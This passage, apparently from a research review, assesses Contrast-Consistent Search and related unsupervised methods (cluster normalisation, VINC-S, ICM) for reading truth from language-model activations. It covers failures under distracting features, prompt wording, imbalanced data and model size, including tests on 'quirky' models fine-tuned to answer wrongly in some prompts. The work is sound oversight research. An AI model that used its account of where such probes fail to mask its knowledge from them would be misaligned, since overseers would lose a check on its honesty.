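- The literal wording added instructions to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
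- The professor wording presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith, whose responses followed.

On Chinchilla, the default wording gave the lowest accuracy, and the difference was greatest for PCA and k-means. The other two wordings also separated true and false answers more clearly in the activations. The literal wording raised accuracy without mentioning the professor, so the improvement did not depend on naming an expert. The results were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

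Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, where accuracy on TruthfulQA varied too much between probes for them to draw a conclusion. They also considered many of its questions ambiguous. A later test also found TruthfulQA difficult for CCS: *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 63.0% accuracy even after choosing the best layer and the better sign. Laurito and colleagues therefore turned to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that also includes common misconceptions, and obtained clearer results:

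| Wording | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 66 | 66 | 81 | 72 |
| Literal | 73 | 79 | 81 | 71 |
| Professor | 76 | 79 | 81 | 65 |

All figures are percentages. The supervised probe was equally accurate with all three wordings, so the instructions only made the correct answer easier to find without labels, presumably by making it more prominent. Whether CCS looks useful depends on the wording, since it was six points less accurate than the model's own answers with the default wording and eleven points more accurate with the professor wording.

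A warning about myths clarifies what "true" is supposed to mean, so Farquhar and colleagues go too far when they describe the instructions as an irrelevant aspect of the prompt. But they are right that, in practice, a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on the instructions. They could identify the better wording only by comparing the probes' answers with an answer key, and there is no key for questions that nobody can answer.

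### Does CCS always follow the most prominent feature?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods seem to discover whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Their company experiment shows that this doesn't always hold for CCS, since many probes followed Alice's rule even though the correct choice was the larger source of variation under PCA.

Results from Schouten and Bloem show another exception. They ran CCS and PCA on Llama-2-7b, using the activations of the full stop after the answer, and also checked which of the first five principal components best matched the truth:

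| Dataset | CCS, median of 30 starts | First component (PCA) | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 | 56 | Fourth: 94 |
| Locations of cities | 98 | 51 | Second: 97 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | Second: 92 |

The figures are percentages. Truth was not the most prominent feature in any of these datasets, measured by variance in the differences between paired activations. PCA missed it, but CCS found it from every random start. Schouten and Bloem suspect that PCA had found directions along which the activations vary a lot in general. CCS's consistency term penalises such a direction unless it gives the two texts in a pair opposite scores.

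So the consistency condition does help in some cases, and CCS is better described as favouring the most prominent features that give the two texts opposite scores. But the condition does not rule out the combination of a label with "Banana", a match with Alice's opinion or her rule about companies, because each of these also gives the two texts opposite scores.

### Features that nobody planted

One could object that the experiments with planted features are artificial. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a distraction into every prompt, told the model that everyone agreed with Alice, and repeated her opinion when one mention had no effect. The results show that CCS can fail, but give little evidence of how often it would fail on an ordinary dataset.

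The advantage of planting a feature is that the experimenter knows what it is and can measure whether a probe follows it. When CCS performs badly on an ordinary dataset, its low accuracy doesn't show what it found instead. The TruthfulQA experiment answers part of the objection, since instructions that a researcher might naturally use were enough to change the result. But it doesn't identify a feature that replaced truth under the default wording.

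Schouten and Bloem found a likely example in COPA, the original study's dataset of plausible causes and effects. They ranked directions in Llama-2-7b's activations by how strongly the two texts in each pair opposed each other, then read the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction. That direction appeared to separate unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For a host who served dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction identified the correct option with 70% accuracy. Across random starts, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% and a best of 68%, so most probes missed information that was present in the activations.

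The two options in these questions tend to differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, even though nobody added sentiment as a distraction. The evidence that the top direction represents sentiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from reading examples rather than measuring how well the direction predicts sentiment. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, later reported a similar problem with political statements, where most methods followed a statement's political stance even when the prompt asked about its accuracy.

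Schouten and Bloem also found that CCS varied most between random starts on datasets where no single direction stood out. Researchers can therefore treat disagreement between starts as a warning sign, and they can check for it without labels. Agreement gives little assurance that the probes have found truth, because in the Chinchilla experiment where the prompts stated Alice's opinion, the probes agreed but predicted her opinion instead of the correct answer.

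## Have changes to the method fixed these failures?

Changes to CCS have only partly fixed these failures. Researchers have made unsupervised probes more accurate on some of the prompts that misled CCS. A newer method that uses no probe does almost as well on several benchmarks as training on correct labels. But no method has worked reliably in tests where another feature is more prominent than truth, where nearly all the training examples have the same answer, or where some questions have no answer.

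### Normalising similar questions together

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster normalisation for distracting features such as "Banana" and "Shed". Ordinary centring averages over all the reviews at once, so it leaves the combination of label and extra word in place. Cluster normalisation sorts the reviews into groups that share the distracting feature and centres each group separately:

1. Average the two activation vectors of each contrast pair. Most of what depends on the answer cancels out, leaving what the two texts share, such as the extra word.
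2. Group the pairs by these averages, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. Within each group, subtract the mean "positive" vector from every "positive" vector and divide by the standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" vectors.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

The invented scores below are for texts that end with "positive". Each score shifts by 5 depending on the extra word, and by 1 depending on whether the label is correct.

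| Review | Extra word | Score | After ordinary centring | After cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 6 | 6 | +1 |
| Unfavourable | Banana | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Favourable | Shed | −4 | −4 | +1 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | −6 | −6 | −1 |

The four scores average zero, so ordinary centring changes nothing and the extra word still determines the sign of each score. The average is 5 in the "Banana" group and −5 in the "Shed" group. Subtracting each group's average from its scores leaves only the effect of the correct answer.

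The method recovered much of the lost accuracy on Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | CCS, before → after | PCA, before → after | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |

All figures are percentages. Laurito and colleagues normalised by cluster only during training and used ordinary centring for the test questions, so the gains come from finding a better direction rather than from normalising the test data by cluster.

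The method works only if the groups are based on the distraction and not on something that determines the right answer. Suppose the algorithm had grouped the reviews in the table above by whether they were favourable, which the two texts of a pair also share. "Positive" would then be the correct answer for every review in one group and for none in the other. Centring would remove the effect of the correct answer and leave scores of +5 and −5, which depend only on the extra word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the average of each pair contains no information about the knowledge they want to find. They believe this holds in practice but say it may need more investigation.

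Cluster normalisation also didn't reduce sensitivity to instructions. On CommonClaim, where telling the model to avoid myths had improved the probes, the normalisation changed no average by more than one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues conclude that it can remove a distraction but can't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

In a later test, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on Llama 3.1 8B, even with a distraction. Canavan and colleagues had added a professor's opinion to maths problems. One possible reason for the result is that the professor's answer was a number that differed from problem to problem, and the model had to work out which of two solutions the professor agreed with. The prompts may therefore not have formed clear groups, the way prompts do when half of them contain the same word.

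### Changing the loss

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with one that makes its main trade-off explicit. Let *A* and *B* be the scores of the two texts in a contrast pair, with θ fixed at length one. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

*L*(MD) = λ · mean[(*A* + *B*)²] − (1 − λ) · mean[(*A* − *B*)²]

The first term penalises pairs whose scores don't cancel out, and the second rewards pairs whose scores are far apart. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. At λ = 0, only the second term counts, and the method is equivalent to PCA on differences. At λ = ½, the loss simplifies to twice the mean of *AB*, which is lowest when the two scores are large and opposite.

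PCA leaves a tie between the inconsistent scores (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and the consistent scores (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With any λ above zero, the first term breaks the tie in favour of the consistent scores, because the mean of (*A* + *B*)² is 16 for the inconsistent scores and 0 for the consistent ones.

Fry and colleagues tested the loss on five of the original datasets, using UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model. They first chose the λ that gave directions closest to those found by CCS. This λ was always at least 0.9, which suggests that CCS puts most of its weight on consistency. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS.

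They then chose λ for accuracy instead. Average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for PCA and 86.7% for a supervised probe. But the gain over CCS came mostly from giving the consistency term less weight. Three of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations account for about four-fifths of the gain, and in all three the chosen λ was 0, which reduces the method to PCA on differences.

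Choosing λ for accuracy also requires labels, so the better result isn't unsupervised. Fry and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough. The probe's confidence would be a poor substitute for labels. On BoolQ, CCS was more confident with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder than with those from its decoder, but it was 52% accurate with the encoder and 98% with the decoder. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the specific loss isn't essential, which agrees with Emmons's argument.

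### Adding paraphrases and labels

In spring 2023, EleutherAI and outside collaborators began a follow-up to CCS that they hoped would be more robust. Their method, VINC-S, scores a direction by four criteria, each with an adjustable weight:

- **Variance:** the scores should differ widely between statements.
- **Invariance:** paraphrases of the same statement should get similar scores.
- **Negative covariance:** a statement and its negation should get opposite scores.
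- **Supervision:** where labels are available, the average true statement should score differently from the average false one.

The best direction for any set of weights is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which a computer can find directly. VINC-S therefore has no random starting point, so it avoids the variation between runs that affects CCS. The sign of the direction is still ambiguous, and EleutherAI used labelled examples to resolve it.

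Adding a paraphrase-invariance requirement excludes some features that satisfy the CCS loss. For example, a probe that detected a random word would fail if that word changed between paraphrases. But a probe that tracked Alice's opinion or a common misconception would still pass, because neither depends on how the question is worded.

EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions that a model answered truthfully and tested them on harder ones that it had learned to answer wrongly, using the Quirky Models benchmark. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, the results were:

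| Method | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Supervision only | 0.63 |
| Equal variance and negative covariance, as in PCA on differences | 0.611 |

The best settings all included variance and left out negative covariance. Negation consistency, the central idea of CCS, made the probes' average performance across layers worse. At the layer EleutherAI's selection rule picked, almost any settings that included variance worked well. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most.

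VINC-S improved on simple supervision by less than 0.02, and even that probably overstates the gain, because EleutherAI chose the best settings by their scores on the benchmark. Another weakness is that the test used activations from the answer token, which the models' fine-tuning had not covered. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful", since no version generalised predictably better than the others.

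A more recent paper, *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger improvement, with 82.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B compared with 74.2% for CCS, but its method uses the correct answers. For each question, the method selects internal features that distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect ones, keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer, and strengthens them. It can't be applied in this form to questions whose answers nobody knows, so the comparison with CCS isn't fair.

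### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which Burns co-wrote, departs further from the original design. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, then fine-tunes the model on them instead of training a probe.

ICM gives each set of labels a score:

*U* = α · Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

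Here *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* is its label, and *P* is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label after reading the others. The first part measures mutual predictability. It is high when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The second part counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search works as follows:

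1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling both and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

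The third step matters because the penalty for contradictions is small. Suppose the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, so the logarithms sum to about −0.4. If one label doesn't fit the others and the probabilities become 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the sum falls to about −3.4. With α at its usual starting value of 50, this lowers the score by nearly 150 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only a point or two. The researchers found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM corrects them directly.

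Like CCS, ICM doesn't need to be given correct answers, and it uses the fact that contradictory statements can't both be true. But it reads the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, so it gives up the protection against repeating human opinion that Burns had hoped to gain by avoiding outputs. It does use pretrained models, though, which have not been trained to please human raters.

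Unlike CCS, which treats its two groups symmetrically, ICM has a way to choose the sign, because it uses the words "True" and "False", which already mean something to the model. If "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labeled "True", the model will assign a higher probability to the label "True" for "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests". Reversing every label would make the whole set less probable.

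ICM did much better than CCS on three benchmarks:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) |

The figures are percentages. The researchers used the answers to choose CCS's best layer and better sign, which favours CCS. ICM has the advantage that its figures come from fine-tuning the language model, while CCS trains only a linear probe. The gap on TruthfulQA is still striking, since that dataset targets common misconceptions. Llama's developers have not released its training data, so the researchers could not check whether it included the benchmark's answers. They point out that the model was only about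 60% accurate when asked directly, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

ICM also did well on a task people find difficult. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on the correct labels. So although ICM relies on a model's outputs, it isn't limited to what people can judge. But knowing an author's gender helps a model predict text, so the result doesn't show what ICM would do where human writing points to a wrong answer.

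Logical consistency again mattered less than mutual predictability, which the researchers consider the main reason for ICM's success. Without logical consistency, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca it was essential, but mainly because the search almost always gave every example the same label without it.

ICM includes mutual predictability to address the criticism by Farquhar and colleagues that many features besides truth can satisfy logical consistency. This excludes arbitrary labels, such as those assigned by coin toss, because the model couldn't predict one from the others. But it doesn't exclude labels based on another concept the model has learned. If animals were labeled by whether they live in water instead of whether they are mammals, the model could predict the labels from one another just as well. ICM will find the intended concept only if it is the one the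 model most readily infers from the examples.

The researchers demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the sun mattered, so the failure is reasonable, but it confirms that ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent.

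*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why methods like ICM work. It treats a pretrained model as a description of what data usually look like, so a set of labels has a short description if the model assigns it a high joint probability. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. This explains why coherent labels are better than arbitrary ones, but labels that reflect a widespread misconception could also have a short description.

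The researchers also tried ICM on a larger scale. They used it to train a reward model, which rates an assistant's responses, and then used those ratings to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better than the one trained using ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, mostly because of two difficult test sets.

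### Tests on less convenient data

Most of these results come from datasets that suit unsupervised methods. They usually contain equal numbers of true and false examples, every question has a definite answer, and no other feature is more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without each of these advantages and tested CCS alongside several alternatives:

- PCA on differences
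- zero-shot prompting
- bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly shows the model its own earlier answers as examples
- an easy-to-hard probe, trained with labels on simple number comparisons
- a supervised probe and a prompt with correct examples, as upper limits

The researchers used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because earlier work had found that it often produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They helped CCS by using the layer where it worked best on ordinary maths problems and by giving the fully unsupervised probes the better of the two signs.

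In the first dataset, distractions that were likely to be more prominent lowered accuracy more. The dataset contained maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing a solution's tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

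Two other datasets contained competing features that nobody had planted. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, CCS, PCA, prompting and the easy-to-hard probe all followed the statements' political stance more closely than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting, including CCS and PCA, followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. These failures are more worrying than those with "Banana" because the prompt stated clearly what to look for and the competing features came from ordinary data.

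The easy-to-hard probe failed even though it learned from correct labels. Those labels came from a task where political stance played no part, so correct labels on easy questions don't guarantee that a probe will ignore a distraction that appears only in hard ones.

**Imbalanced training sets.** CCS should fail if every training example has the same answer, because centring would then remove the effect of truth as well. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were wrong, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

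Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising but don't explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions differ more from one another than correct ones do. If some are obviously wrong and others nearly right, centring would remove the average effect of being wrong but leave a difference between the two kinds of wrong solution, which a probe could still learn from.

A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences carried out an ordinary task, while others also downloaded and ran a harmful program. In practice, nearly all available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less, except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. That probe doesn't use the training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

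Performance was low even with a balanced set. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to prominent features such as answer length. They also report that safe and harmful sequences were similar in length, so length could distract a probe without helping it find the harmful ones. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the harmful ones, so a method might get some answers right by recognising the weaker model's style.

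**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

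where *G* is the set of scores for the maths solutions and *X* is an equal mixture of the scores for maths and politics. If correct solutions score +1, incorrect ones −1 and all opinions 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If a method scores both kinds of statement in the same way, it is 50%. If a method only separates maths from politics, it is close to zero, because most of the variance comes from the gap between the two subjects.

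No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. CCS separated the statements by subject, which is the same for both texts of a contrast pair, so this is presumably another combination of the kind that made CCS fail with "Banana". Bootstrapped prompting instead marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. A supervised probe that learned to give opinions a middling score performed well, so the activations contained the information that the other methods missed.

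### Do ensembles or easy labels help?

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent direction did not. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA components. In one version, they added probes to the ensemble one at a time and reversed a probe's answers if they matched the existing ensemble's on half or fewer of the training examples.

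This version uses no labels, but agreement among probes isn't evidence of truth if many of them respond to the same distraction. The other version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these counted about 55 times as much as one at chance.

Ensembles of PCA components were the only methods that followed accuracy more than political stance on the political statements, but they did not follow sexual explicitness more than toxicity in the online comments. Weighting the PCA components by their success on easy questions also reduced accuracy on maths in the test with unanswerable questions.

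The second remedy was to train one probe on both the CCS loss for the difficult questions and correct labels for the easy ones. CCS was meant to find the prominent features in the difficult questions, and the labels were meant to rule out those unrelated to truth. This probe still followed political stance and toxicity. On the computer commands, when nearly all the training examples were safe, it did worse than a probe trained only on the easy labels.

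Canavan and colleagues conclude that both remedies sometimes help but neither is reliable. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the full version of ICM might do better than bootstrapped prompting did. They also warn that these failures would be hard to notice in practice, because people would use an unsupervised method mainly where they had no correct answers to check it against.

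## Does CCS get better or worse as models get larger?

The evidence shows no clear trend with model size. CCS has worked well on some models and badly on others of about the same size, and its accuracy has depended more on the task, the prompt and the model's earlier training. Most of the experiments changed several things along with size, so few could have revealed a trend.

### What a fair test needs

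A fair test would compare models from one family that share a design and training data and differ only in size. The experimenter would give every model the same questions in the same wordings and train probes from the same number of random starts.

Choosing the layer takes more care. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and GPT-J has 28, so the twentieth layer is a quarter of the way through one model and almost three quarters of the way through the other. A rule can adjust for this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses the earliest layer *l* that satisfies

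AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule requires some labelled questions, which is acceptable when comparing models.

The experimenter should also use more contrast pairs for larger models, to offset the extra freedom that wider activations give the probe.

Each size also needs its own zero-shot accuracy and supervised ceiling. Larger models tend to know more, so CCS could become more accurate without getting any better at finding what a model knows. These invented percentages show the difference:

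| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | CCS minus zero-shot | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 65 | 75 | +5 | 33% |
| Large | 80 | 82 | 92 | +2 | 17% |

The CCS column alone shows a 17-point improvement here, but CCS's lead over the model's own answers shrinks, and CCS closes a smaller share of the gap between those answers and the ceiling.

### The original six models

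Burns and colleagues used models ranging from about 0.36 billion parameters (RoBERTa) through 1.5 billion (DeBERTa) and 6 billion (GPT-J) to 11 billion (T5, UnifiedQA and T0). But the two smallest are encoder-only, GPT-J is autoregressive and the three largest are encoder-decoders, so any effect of size is mixed up with the effect of architecture. Fine-tuning also varies. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained further on an inference dataset, UnifiedQA and T0 on labelled questions, and GPT-J on neither.

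CCS accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size. It was 78.5% on DeBERTa, well above the figures for GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters, and T5, which has seven times as many. The three largest models have the same design and size, but CCS scored 71.5% on T5, 77.6% on T0 and 82.1% on UnifiedQA, so further training alone made a difference of more than ten points.

### Alice, Bob and the Pythia models

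The Quirky Models study comes closer to a fair test. It fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets separately, producing 96 models. Six of the base models are Pythia models with 0.41, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The other two are Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Each fine-tuned model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 22 + 59 = 91 is true and 22 + 59 = 81 is false. In the dataset of film and product reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. A careless person might make these errors, and answering as Alice takes more knowledge than answering as Bob.

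In the main test, the experimenters trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, and the model answers the hard ones wrongly. The experimenters measured success by

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

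The lower limit, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The upper limit, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

CCS recovered 0.54 of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. PCA on differences also recovered 0.54, and a supervised probe on the same contrast pairs recovered 0.75. For questions about capitals and authors, the gap was so small that this measure is unreliable. On the other tasks, the fraction CCS recovered ranged from 0.28 on science questions to 0.93 on review sentiment.

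The main strength of CCS was that its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers. Its performance on Alice's easy questions also predicted its performance on Bob's hard ones well, so a researcher could use the easy questions to judge whether a CCS probe was likely to work on the hard ones. However, CCS often did poorly even on the easy questions.

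When the experimenters then trained CCS on all the examples, easy and hard, from both Alice's and Bob's prompts, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.15. In principle, a method without labels should have an advantage here, because it can learn from the questions people can't check, but they conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One possible reason for the drop is that prompts from both characters give the probe another feature to find, namely whether the character would agree with the answer.

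The share of the gap recovered increased with the capability of the base model. But this trend is an average over all the probing methods, most of which are supervised, so the trend for CCS alone could be flat or falling.

The study's other figures give some indirect evidence about CCS itself. CCS averages 0.54 across all eight models and 0.53 without Pythia-12B. If the models count equally, CCS recovered about 0.6 on Pythia-12B, although rounding allows anything from 0.54 to 0.68, so it doesn't seem to have collapsed on the largest Pythia model. On Mistral 7B it recovered 0.67, but the supervised probe on contrast pairs also did better there, at 0.87. CCS recovered 77% as much as the supervised probe on Mistral and 72% as much on average, so its better result on Mistral is probably due mostly to the model, not to CCS finding a larger share of what the model encodes.

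The wording of the prompts had a much larger effect. The figures below are all for Mistral 7B:

| Prompt wording | CCS | Supervised probe on contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Ten or more varied templates, mixed at random | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Varied templates that all end with the same question | 0.52 | 0.65 |

With mixed templates, CCS recovered nothing, while the supervised probe's performance hardly dropped. Two studies could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about how model size affects CCS just because they used different prompts.

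The experimenters released their models, data and code, so other researchers could extract the CCS results for the six Pythia models without fine-tuning anything new. Those results would allow a comparison within one model family, which the published average doesn't show.

### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, report the most apparent improvement with size. They tested whether CCS could separate harmful statements from safe ones in sixteen models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. One pair of statements is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Other pairs differ only in the word "not". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, as in ordinary CCS, and trained probes on every layer.

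| Models | Layers with accuracy of at least 62.5% | Layers with accuracy of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models below 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| Seven models from 2 to 9 billion parameters | 52.4% | 28% |

The difference is large, but size is only one of several possible causes. All seven larger models are autoregressive versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, while the smaller group includes encoder-only models, encoder-decoder models and GPT-2, which is several years older. The larger models also had newer and presumably better training data. The sixteen models include same-family pairs, such as Gemma 2B and 9B, but these percentages combine all the models in each group.

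The share of layers is also a poor measure of how well CCS would work in practice, because a researcher needs only one good layer and a way to find it. A model with many mediocre layers would score higher than a model with one excellent layer and thirty useless ones.

To check whether the probes responded to meaning, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They measured the effect with a contradiction index:

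CI = *p*(safe, "Yes") × *p*(harmful, "Yes") + *p*(safe, "No") × *p*(harmful, "No")

The index is high when a probe accepts or rejects both statements of a pair. For example, if the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.14 with "Yes" and 0.86 with "No", the index is about 0.20. If it gives the safe statement 0.85 with "Yes" and 0.15 with "No", and the harmful one 0.88 with "Yes" and 0.12 with "No", the index is about 0.77.

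On the larger models, replacing "not" changed the index by an average of 0.32. Switching between the two real datasets, one of which also contained rephrased pairs, changed it by only 0.07. The probes on these models therefore depended on the negation, not just on the other words in the sentence. The smaller models separated the statements too poorly to show a clear difference.

This is good evidence that CCS can find a feature in the larger models that reverses when "not" reverses the meaning. But the feature may represent how offensive a statement is rather than whether it is true. Most of the harmful statements are false, so we can't tell the two apart using these datasets.

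Sadiekh and colleagues take their results as confirmation that the approach scales. The results support this in the sense that researchers can apply the same measurements to small and large models, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from size.

### Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Canavan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B, using CCS and other methods on each to detect harmful sequences of computer commands. They used the same data and prompts for both models and chose the layer by the same rule.

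With equal numbers of safe and harmful training examples, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the 8B model. Canavan and colleagues report the 70B result only in a graph. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, CCS's AUROC did not exceed 0.75 on either model.

The easy-to-hard probe improved much more clearly, from an AUROC of 0.67 on the 8B model to 0.87 on the 70B model. The larger model's activations contained a direction that separated safe from harmful commands well, and labels from an unrelated task were enough to find it. CCS, trained on examples that were nearly all safe, missed most of this information. This suggests that the answer can become easier to read from a larger model's activations without CCS improving. However, the comparison covers only one task and two model sizes, and the imbalance made the problem harder for CCS but not for the easy-to-hard probe.

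TruthfulQA allows a rougher comparison. The paper that introduced MechELK reported 74.2% for CCS on Llama-3-8B. The forum post *CCS on compound sentences* reports 75.9% for Llama 3 70B, almost the same with nearly nine times as many parameters. However, the two experiments used different prompts, and such choices can change the result by much more than 1.7 points. The study that introduced ICM also used a Llama model and got only 63.0% from CCS on TruthfulQA.

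The forum post also shows how much two models of the same size can differ. Its author trained CCS on simple answers, on pairs of answers joined with "and", and on pairs joined with "or". All figures are percentages:

| Trained and tested on | CCS, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Untrained probes, Llama 2 / Llama 3 | Supervised, Llama 2 / Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 75.9 | 75.9 | 60.2 / 65.4 | 97.9 / 97.7 |
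| Joined with "and" | 61.7 | 75.2 | 58.4 / 57.3 | 97.4 / 97.2 |
| Joined with "or" | 61.5 | 60.0 | 56.4 / 55.1 | 97.2 / 96.9 |

CCS was equally accurate on both models for simple answers, but 13.5 points more accurate on Llama 3 when "and" joined the answers. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain that difference. Even at that size, CCS was more than 20 points less accurate than the supervised probe on both models.

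These results also matter for the proposed way of finding the sign without labels, which needs a probe trained on simple statements to work on joined ones. Such a probe was about 75% accurate on statements joined with "and" on both models, but only 63.8% and 61.0% accurate on those joined with "or", which the procedure uses as a check. The post's author suspects that accuracy was lower because "or" is ambiguous, since "A or B" can either allow or exclude both being true.

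### Results by number of parameters

The table puts these results together with some from earlier experiments. Percentages are accuracies unless the row says otherwise.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Task | CCS | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small models | 0.11 to under 2 | Harmful or safe statements | 1.6% of layers reach 75% | None | Sadiekh and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 0.36 | Ten datasets | 62.1% | Zero-shot 64.3%, supervised 79.8% | Burns and colleagues |
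| Eight models | 0.41–12 | Bob's hard questions | 0.54 of gap | Supervised 0.75 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* |
| DeBERTa | 1.5 | Ten datasets | 78.5% | Zero-shot 76.3%, supervised 86.1% | Burns and colleagues |
| Seven larger models | 2–9 | Harmful or safe statements | 28% of layers reach 75% | None | Sadiekh and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 6 | Ten datasets | 61.7% | Zero-shot 56.0%, supervised 78.1% | Burns and colleagues |
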